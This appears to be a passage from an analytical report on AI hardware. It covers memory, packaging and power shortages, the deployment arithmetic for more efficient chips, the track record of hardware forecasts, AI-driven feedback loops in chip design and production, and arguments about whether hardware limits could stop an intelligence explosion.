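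Memory makers benefit when customers expect scarcity, and a lawsuit accuses the three largest of fixing supply and prices. Investors have worried about a glut instead, which Wang (2026) describes in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*. A glut would make it easier for a newcomer to buy memory, but it would probably come with weaker demand for AI hardware in general.

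Advanced packaging is also scarce, though supply is growing fast. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates that TSMC can package 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and aims for 227,000 in 2027. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, gives a similar figure based on market talk. The research firm DIGITIMES expects demand to average 180,000 wafers a month in 2027, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. The shortage could therefore ease during 2027 if TSMC meets its target early enough. Testing is another constraint because Rubin may take up to seven times as long to test as the H100's generation.

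Power takes the longest to add. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, counted orders for 110 gigawatts of gas turbines at the end of 2025, but manufacturers could make only 60 to 70 gigawatts, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026). Large turbines now take more than five years to arrive and smaller ones take 18 to 36 months, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. The average wait for a power transformer was 128 weeks in a 2025 survey in National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*. AI companies are finding ways to shorten the wait for power. Anthropic reportedly took over another firm's orders for up to 1.7 gigawatts of gas engines, with delivery within two years, according to Legal 500's *The Juice Is Worth The (Mechanical) Squeeze* (2026).

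| Step | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment for advanced packaging | Up to 8 months | Tom's Hardware |
| Ordinary data centre | 1–2 years | Epoch AI |
| Very large data centre | 1–3 years | Epoch AI |
| Major factory upgrade | 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Power transformer | 2.5 years | National Law Review |
| New leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years | Epoch AI |
| Large gas turbine | Over 5 years | The Vanguard USA |

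These shortages affect challengers in different ways. A chip that saves power becomes more valuable when its owner can't get a turbine. Makers of chips that need the same stacked memory as GPUs have to compete for it with customers who have already signed contracts. Designs that keep the weights on the processor, such as those of Groq and Cerebras, avoid that competition but need more silicon.

### How much deployment a better chip needs

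Suppose a new chip does k times as many useful operations per joule as existing ones, and owners move a share s of their power to it. The rest of the power does what it did before, so total capacity becomes

(1 − s) + k × s = 1 + (k − 1)s

times the old level. For a chip that is 100 times as efficient, this is 1 + 99s, so moving 1% of the power almost doubles capacity.

| Advantage of the new chip | 1% of power | 10% of power | All power | Share needed to double capacity |
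|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2 | 100% |
| 5-fold | 1.04 | 1.4 | 5 | 25% |
| 10-fold | 1.09 | 1.9 | 10 | 11% |
| 100-fold | 1.99 | 10.9 | 100 | 1% |

A chip that was truly 100 times as energy-efficient would matter long before it replaced GPUs. The world's AI chips used a little over 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, so the new chips could match their computing capacity with about 100 megawatts, less than many individual data centres use.

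But even chips that use much less power might be needed in very large numbers. The existing stock is equivalent to about 15 million H100s. If each new chip were as fast as an H100 and used a hundredth of the power, matching that stock would take 15 million chips, more than half of the 26 million high-end accelerators that DIGITIMES expects the whole industry to ship in 2027. Adiabatic chips would face this problem because they save energy by running slowly. If each chip were instead 100 times as fast as an H100 at the same power, 150,000 would be enough, but each would need about 17 times Rubin's memory bandwidth to keep the H100's ratio of memory bandwidth to computing speed.

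The advantage also has to hold for the complete system. In the earlier example of analogue chips, matrix arithmetic uses 80% of the energy. If only that arithmetic becomes 100 times more energy-efficient, doubling capacity takes about a quarter of the power instead of 1%.

A twofold improvement would add much more capacity than the table indicates if it came from an established manufacturer. Epoch AI estimates that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, the chips added during a year make up 62% of the total at the end of the year, if none are retired. A manufacturer that already supplies most of the market can therefore spread a twofold gain through most of the world's capacity in a year or two. A start-up with the same chip would first have to build up production, and the established manufacturer would keep improving its own chips in the meantime. Moving 1% of the electricity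 to a chip 100 times as efficient would roughly double capacity, which ordinary growth does in about nine months.

Google's TPU shows how fast an alternative can grow when it uses the existing supply chain. Its supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI. The total computing power of those shipments grew faster, doubling to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, because the newer chips were more powerful. But the TPU is a silicon chip with ordinary stacked memory, and Google had been developing it for more than a decade.

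### When forecasters expect today's chips to level off

Most published hardware forecasts predict when the present technology will stop improving, which is easier than predicting when a successor will arrive. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explain almost all the progress in performance. It then extended both trends until they met a limit. In its model, transistors stop shrinking at a size drawn from a range that starts at 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom, and the number of cores stops growing when each core has the fewest transistors it can work with.

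In 1,000 simulations, the median date was 2030 for the first limit and 2033 for the second. Epoch AI concluded that GPU performance would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. The model leaves out stacked chips, new kinds of computing and the specialized circuits that do most AI arithmetic today. GPUs could therefore level off in 32-bit arithmetic as predicted while their AI performance kept rising.

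The price forecast in the same study seems to contain an error. It gives 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar at the limit, assuming that a GPU lasts three years. But a GPU that runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for three years does about 10²² FLOP in total, so the figure appears to be per GPU. For a $1,000 card, the range would be 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar.

Industry forecasts give similar dates. The 2022 edition of the industry's roadmap forecast that the shrinking of chip features would slow and level off around 2028. Paolo Gargini, who chaired the roadmap, expected chip-printing to reach its limits around 2029, according to Asterisk. These forecasts rest on much the same facts about small transistors and light, so they are not independent.

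Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors used estimates of the brain's computation to forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI. According to Epoch AI, she expected the price of computation to fall by a factor of about a million from its 2020 level, through smaller transistors, specialised chips and greater economic efficiency, and then level off. She assumed the price would halve about every 2.5 years, so the whole fall would take 50 years. In 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, mainly for reasons other than hardware.

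Large expert surveys forecast progress in AI, not when a successor to silicon will be on sale. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) cites a survey of 2,778 researchers that gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, and a panel of 205 experts whose median date for AGI was 2050. Dates for silicon's successors come mostly from the companies developing them. Vaire, for example, hopes to have a competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. A company that is raising money has reasons to choose an early date.

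### How earlier forecasts turned out

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, which means 32% more computation per dollar each year. That has been fairly accurate so far. The long-run trend is about 30% a year, though the rise from 2023 to 2025 was faster, at 49% a year.

Intel's forecast is harder to score because it doesn't state the arithmetic precision. In 2022 the company projected chips that could do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s around 2030. The H100 reached that speed in 16-bit arithmetic in 2022, so by that measure the projected date was about eight years too late. No GPU has come close in 32-bit arithmetic without special matrix circuits, so by that measure the forecast is still undecided.

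The clearest failed forecast concerned memory. In 2023 Asterisk noted that memory bandwidth had grown 30-fold in 20 years while arithmetic speed had grown 90,000-fold. It estimated that training computation could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040 unless developers let the time spent moving data more than double. The article said this would mean "getting GPT-5 in 2040". OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 in August 2025. The name is weak evidence, since a company can call any model GPT-5, but training computation has grown about fivefold a year, so it passed the limit forecast for 2030 within about a year.

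The bound failed because it used the trend for ordinary memory. Accelerators use stacked memory, which improved much faster, with bandwidth rising almost sixfold from the H100 to Rubin. Developers also spread each model over more chips, each with its own memory. Asterisk had named stacked memory and better algorithms as possible ways to avoid the limit. Its other estimates are not yet settled, including a five- to 1,000-fold gain from replacing transistors, which it called very uncertain.

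The forecasts in Epoch AI's 2025 essay have also been too pessimistic so far. Epoch AI observed that OpenAI's spending on computation was growing 2.2-fold a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. But it expected each tenfold increase in scale to lengthen lead times by about a year, delaying that cluster to around 2035. In November 2026 it put the growth in compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. In the essay, Epoch AI had also expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, about two years later than it now forecasts. The slowdown may still come, and growth in spending across the whole market did slow in 2025.

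These forecasts were all wrong because they treated an obstacle as fixed when companies had strong reasons to remove it. Forecasts of new technologies have tended instead to be too optimistic, as Kurzweil's was about nanotube circuits and HP's was about memristors.

### Three ways AI could speed up its own hardware

A new technology could add capacity sooner than past technologies did if AI speeds up the work. Forethought describes three feedback loops. In the first, AI writes better AI software. In the second, AI designs better chips, which run more AI to design the next ones. In the third, AI and robots build more chip factories and power stations, whose output supports more AI and more robots.

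Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgments about whether progress would accelerate, not how soon. Chip production has the highest estimate but is also the slowest loop, because factories take years to build, while software can change in weeks.

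Forethought estimates an upper limit on chip production from the energy available. AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and this share could perhaps grow 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases could let chip production grow about 300,000-fold, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's output with solar collectors in space would add about nine more orders of magnitude.

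Reaching even the estimate for Earth would require enormous changes. Raising electricity generation 3,000-fold with solar panels of 20% efficiency would mean capturing more than half of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. At late-2025 prices, buying 100,000 times as many AI chips each year would cost about 200 times the world's annual economic output. The estimate therefore depends on AI and robots having made chips far cheaper or the economy far larger. According to Epoch AI, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief when OpenAI head Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024.

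The early part of this growth doesn't require new technology, though. TSMC plans to double its packaging capacity in a year, and a hundredfold rise in AI's share of electricity would by itself add as much computing power as replacing every AI chip with one 100 times as capable. If the number of AI chips doubled every year, a hundredfold increase would take less than seven years, and a new technology may take as long to reach the market.

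### AI in chip design so far

AI already helps to design chips, with real but modest gains:

- In 2022 NVIDIA reported that an AI system had designed an adder 25% smaller than one from standard design software, at the same speed. The H100's generation contains nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits.
- In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaChip system had arranged 25 blocks of a TPU with wires 6.2% shorter on average than in layouts by human experts.
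- In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to improve programs, had made an important step in training its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

The companies measured all these gains themselves, and Igor Markov, whose review of physical limits appeared earlier, has disputed the 2021 study behind AlphaChip. Amdahl's law also limits the overall gains, as the 23% and 1% in the third example show. If wires use half of a block's energy, AlphaChip's 6.2% reduction in wire length saves about 3% of the block's energy, equal to a little over a month of progress at 28% a year.

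AI may now be more capable than these results suggest, because the systems are older than today's leading models. AI could also help GPUs' competitors in particular, by writing the software that new chips lack. If a model could convert existing programs to run on a new chip in days, GPUs would lose part of the advantage that Hooker describes.

### Factories, experiments and money

Faster design shortens only the design stage. Suppose a new technology takes ten years to reach the market, with four spent on design and analysis and six on making, testing and building. If AI did the design and analysis ten times as fast, the total would fall to 6.4 years, and it would still be six years if AI did them instantly.

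Parts of the remaining six years are hard to shorten. A wafer spends about three months or more in a leading factory, so each correction to a design takes at least that long. A common reliability test runs chips hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. AI could reduce the number of attempts by predicting which designs will work, but it needs measurements to learn from, and there are few for a new material. Money and effort can shorten construction. According to Epoch AI, xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a typical one takes one to two years. But chip factories need more specialised equipment, which alone takes 12 to 18 months to arrive.

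The length of the cycle also limits how fast a feedback loop can grow. In Burtsev's model, a reproduction number R measures how much each improvement in AI helps further research, relative to how quickly that research gets harder. If R is above 1, improvements build on each other. But an advantage can grow at most R-fold per cycle, however many researchers or AI systems work on it, because each improvement must be in use before it can help produce the next.

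If R is 2 and a software cycle takes half a year, as Burtsev assumes, the advantage can grow up to fourfold a year. The limit falls to 1.26-fold a year if each cycle requires a new chip and takes three years, and to 1.15-fold if it requires a new factory and takes five years. A strong loop in hardware could therefore add little in its first few years but produce large gains over decades.

Burtsev also models what happens when software improves faster than the hardware that runs it. He defines physical headroom as the available computing capacity divided by the capacity AGI needs, measured at the moment when software alone would allow AGI. He assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much capacity as AGI, and that capacity grows 28% a year (a continuous rate of 0.25). In his scenario, software alone would take 11.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. The dates below follow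 from these assumptions.

| Headroom at AGI | Delay to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | 11.8 |
| 2 | None | 15.6 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 years | 18.4 |

He calls these values illustrative, and his growth rate is far below the recent 2.6-fold a year. At the recent rate, capacity would grow 100-fold in less than five years, so capacity would barely delay a transition that takes software 12 years. But in his fastest scenario, software gets from AGI to superintelligence in under six months. In that scenario, with a headroom of 2, capacity would need about four years to catch up even at the recent rate.

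Hardware would therefore limit AI most if software improved very quickly, and a chip that did 100 times as much computing per watt would be most valuable then. If the headroom were 2, moving half of the power to such chips would raise it to 101, enough for both stages. But the chip would already have to be in mass production, because a company that started developing it when the shortage appeared would probably finish after ordinary growth had closed the gap.

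## What an argument about the limits of machine intelligence may assume

The argument from hardware limits usually runs as follows:

1. An intelligence of a given level needs computing capacity C.
2. Available technology can't supply C.
3. Therefore, nobody will build that intelligence.

*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would need far more energy than a highly industrialised nation has. Stiefel and Coggan reason that it would have to outperform a large population rather than one brain, and they expect it to be orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than brains. But by Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain does only about five times as many operations per joule as today's chips, so their argument depends on a much higher estimate of how much a brain computes.

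Even if both premises are true, they support only the conclusion that nobody will build the intelligence with today's technology. To drop that qualification, the argument needs two more premises, which usually go unstated:

- No new technology will supply C.
- No new algorithm will reduce C to an amount that technology can supply.

Stiefel and Coggan's preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, states that present-day computing technology "will prevent" superintelligence. The published paper calls it "a significant if not insurmountable barrier", which is closer to what facts about present-day technology can support. Dettmers's case against AGI also needs the unstated premises, because it rests on how GPUs and their memory work.

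In *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, the forum user hippke gives a 90% probability to the assumption that computers can't get around the Landauer limit and about 80% to the assumption that intelligence grows less than proportionally with computation. If the two are independent, the probability that both hold is about 72%. One reader replied that the assumptions imply only that growth will stop at some point, which could be long after machines have surpassed people.

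Another reader objected to hippke's energy cost of about one euro for 10²² operations. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, roughly 1/50,000 of Forethought's ceiling for ordinary computing. The figure therefore corresponds to a fairly good future chip, not a physical limit.

### From possible to probable

The usual reply also has a gap:

1. Physics allows a technology that supplies C.
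2. People have strong reasons to build it, and engineers have overcome such limits before.
3. Therefore, someone will build it in time.

Kurzweil's curve is the best-known support for the second premise, but neither premise gives a probability or a date. To show that an outcome is probable and not just possible, a forecaster has to estimate the chance of each step. Suppose there is a 50% chance that researchers get a full-scale machine working, a 50% chance that a factory can then make it at a competitive price, and a 40% chance that customers then install it in large numbers by 2035. The chance of all three is 10%. These numbers are illustrative, but the 40% would clearly be different for 2030 or 2050, so a probability without a date means little.

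The same gap appeared when readers of hippke's post discussed the brain. One pointed out that a person's brain uses only about 3 megawatt-hours by the age of 20, so physics must allow great intelligence on that much energy. Another objected that this leaves out evolution's work in producing the genome, which holds about 700 megabytes. The first replied that writing 700 megabytes could take as little as 6 picojoules, and that the work of finding the design doesn't affect physical limits. That is correct, but the amount of work needed greatly affects how soon anyone will have such a design.

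Some arguments for very fast progress assume that hardware will keep getting faster. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", in which AI systems design the processors they run on and so work faster with each new generation. If each doubling of processor speed takes two years of work as the AI systems experience it, the first takes two calendar years, the second one year and the third six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed. But even a 1,000-fold gain requires ten doublings, and the argument includes no reason to expect the tenth to be as easy as the first.

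Knowing the physical limits doesn't tell us which abilities are possible within them. Genewein and colleagues list limits that would bind any superintelligence, from the speed of light to problems that no algorithm can solve. They add that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

### Who has to prove what

Chalmers divides the possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI designs a more intelligent one, into three groups. Structural obstacles stop intelligence from continuing to amplify itself. Correlation obstacles arise if an ability such as programming grows but other important abilities don't grow with it. Manifestation obstacles, which he also calls defeaters, stop people or machines from using an ability they have. Examples are war, lack of motivation and a shortage of resources.

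He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. If a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point, however much hardware is available. If every generation instead gains 10%, a 100-fold increase takes 49 generations. An argument that AI will stop improving therefore doesn't have to assume a hardware limit, and better chips wouldn't refute every such argument.

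Each step in Chalmers's own argument holds only "absent defeaters". In an account of one of his talks, published by IEET, a think tank on ethics and technology, a critic complained that this qualification excludes anything that might get in the way. The exception in the paper is narrower, because it doesn't cover cases in which people or machines lack the ability to begin with. But Chalmers notes that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the ability was never there. He says the choice matters little for his purposes, but it matters a lot here. If a shortage of computing capacity is a defeater, his conclusion is compatible with a hardware ceiling, so it can't be used to argue against one.

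Chalmers separately observes that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run short of something such as energy, but he thinks foreseeable energy supplies would be enough for many generations of AI beyond human level. In his view, people who doubt an intelligence explosion have to say which obstacle will stop it, and people who expect one have to argue that none will.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) puts most of the burden of proof on those who claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this so unlikely at the outset that it needs very strong evidence, and showing that such growth is physically possible isn't enough. He accepts that new methods may get around physical constraints, but expects growth to slow while researchers look for them.

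Thorstad argues that nobody has yet given good enough reasons to expect an intelligence explosion, so people should consider it unlikely, but he doesn't claim that it is impossible. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) also argues against runaway growth, but explicitly doesn't predict that AI will fail to surpass people. Neither work therefore supports the view that AI can't exceed human intelligence.

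Defenders of the singularity hypothesis have responded by arguing for a weaker claim. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying for safety as a strong one and much easier to defend, though they think the strong one deserves attention too. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that rapid, safety-relevant improvement is credible.

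The burden of proof for claims about hardware also depends on how much they assert:

| Claim | What its defender has to show |
|---|---|
| Today's chips can't supply C | A sound estimate of C and measurements of today's chips |
| No technology will supply C by 2035 | Also, that no candidate could reach mass production by then |
| No technology will ever supply C | That C exceeds what physics and the available resources allow |
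| Some technology could supply C | That C is within those limits |
| Some technology will probably supply C by 2035 | A working device, a way to make it in volume and enough time |

Saying that a new technology "cannot be assumed" means that the evidence is too weak for an argument to rely on it, which is different from predicting that it will not arrive, a claim that needs its own evidence. Someone who gives the technology a 10% chance of arriving by 2035 should reject the premise that it will arrive by then. They can reasonably predict that it won't, but any conclusion that depends on this prediction must account for the 10% chance that it will.

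### What more capacity buys

Both the argument and the reply assume that more capacity brings more intelligence. The best-measured version of this link is the power law described earlier, in which the reducible part of a language model's prediction error falls in proportion to (training computation)^(−α).

| Exponent α | Effect of 1,000 times the computation | Computation needed to halve the reducible error |
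|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (assumed) | Error falls 1.4-fold | 1 million times as much |
| 0.093 (small transformers) | Error falls 1.9-fold | 1,700 times as much |

The higher exponent is the one that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and the exponent for the largest models could differ.

Prediction error isn't a measure of ability, so a 1.4-fold fall in error from a 1,000-fold increase in computation may not be as small a gain as it sounds. The error is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens take little intelligence to predict. A model that learned to check a long proof might lower its average error very little, because few tokens depend on that skill. Another model could lower its error by memorising more names and dates. The exponent shows that each further increase in computation reduces error by less, but not how much any particular skill improves.

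Benchmark scores come closer to measuring ability. On Ho, Denain and colleagues' capability scale, using 1,000 times as much training computation adds about as much capability as four years of improvements in algorithms and data. That gain is substantial, but each tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount of capability.

Thorstad argues that this pattern is general. He cites a survey of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He also notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

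However, whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. In the Elo ratings used for chess and Go programs, a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and an 800-point lead means about 100 for every one. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in a program's expected score relative to a fixed opponent's. Chalmers makes the general point that an argument that works for one measure of intelligence will fail for another, such as its logarithm. Anyone who says ability grows slowly with capacity has to say which measure they are using and why that measure matters.

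Extra capacity can also be used to run AI systems faster, or to run more of them, instead of making a system more intelligent. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, therefore distinguishes an explosion in speed from one in intelligence. Genewein and colleagues note that running more copies of an AI doesn't make any one copy more intelligent. But they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would together amount to superintelligence.

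How well such copies would work together is an open question. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume by default that AI research effort grows in proportion to effective compute. One reader objected that identical copies share the same blind spots, and that five runs of a chatbot don't produce ideas five times as good. Kirk-Giannini replied that the copies would work on different tasks, and that hiring more people also has diminishing returns because the best candidates are hired first. If effort grew only with the square root of compute, 1,000 times the compute would produce about 32 times the effort.

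### More ability from the same capacity

C also depends on the algorithm. Suppose that today's technology supplies only a thousandth of the capacity that an AI at a given level needs. If better algorithms cut the requirement by a factor of 3 each year, they would close the gap in a little over six years without any new hardware. At Patel and Han's rate, a factor of 1.57 each year, closing it would take about 15 years.

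The saving also makes existing abilities much cheaper to use. Genewein and colleagues expect better chips and algorithms together to cut costs fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. If chips stopped improving and algorithms alone cut costs threefold each year, the price would still fall to about $17,000. A hardware ceiling could therefore hold back the most capable AI while having much less effect on how widely people use the abilities AI already has.

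But algorithmic progress may slow if computing capacity stops growing, because much of the past gain seems to have depended on ever larger training runs. There may also be levels of ability that no algorithm can reach with today's capacity. An argument about limits therefore can't assume that C will stay where it is, or that it will keep falling at its recent rate.

### Planning with a small chance of a large gain

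Suppose that a new technology has a 10% chance of multiplying capacity by 1,000 by some date, relative to what it would otherwise be, and a 90% chance of adding nothing. The mean gain is

0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1 = 100.9

The median gain is a factor of 1, or no improvement, because more than half of cases have that outcome. Both numbers describe the same belief. A third summary, the geometric mean, averages the logarithms of the gains and gives 1,000^0.1, or about 2.

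| Chance of a 1,000-fold gain | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 1 | 1.07 |
| 10% | 101 | 1 | 2 |
| 30% | 301 | 1 | 8 |
| 60% | 600 | 1,000 | 63 |

The median is the right number for predicting the likely outcome. The mean is right for anything whose value grows in proportion to capacity, such as the number of copies of an AI that the world could run. If ability grows with the logarithm of capacity, as on Ho, Denain and colleagues' scale, the geometric mean is the better guide. A 10% chance of a 1,000-fold gain then adds as much expected ability as a guaranteed doubling of capacity, which the market as a whole currently achieves in less than a year.

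The mean also depends heavily on the size of the possible gain, which is often the least certain number. If the gain were 10,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold, the mean would rise to about 1,000 while the median stayed at 1. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is this uncertain, neither the mean nor the median may be very useful for making decisions.

It is often better to consider the outcomes separately than to average them. In this example, computing capacity has a 10% chance of rising 1,000-fold and otherwise doesn't rise at all. If preparing for the gain costs $1 million and being unprepared would cost $50 million, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of the gain is above 2%. A government facing these costs could prepare for the gain while a power company with different costs plans its grid as if it won't happen, even if both put the chance at 10%. Neither should plan for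 the average, a 101-fold gain, because it is not one of the possible outcomes.
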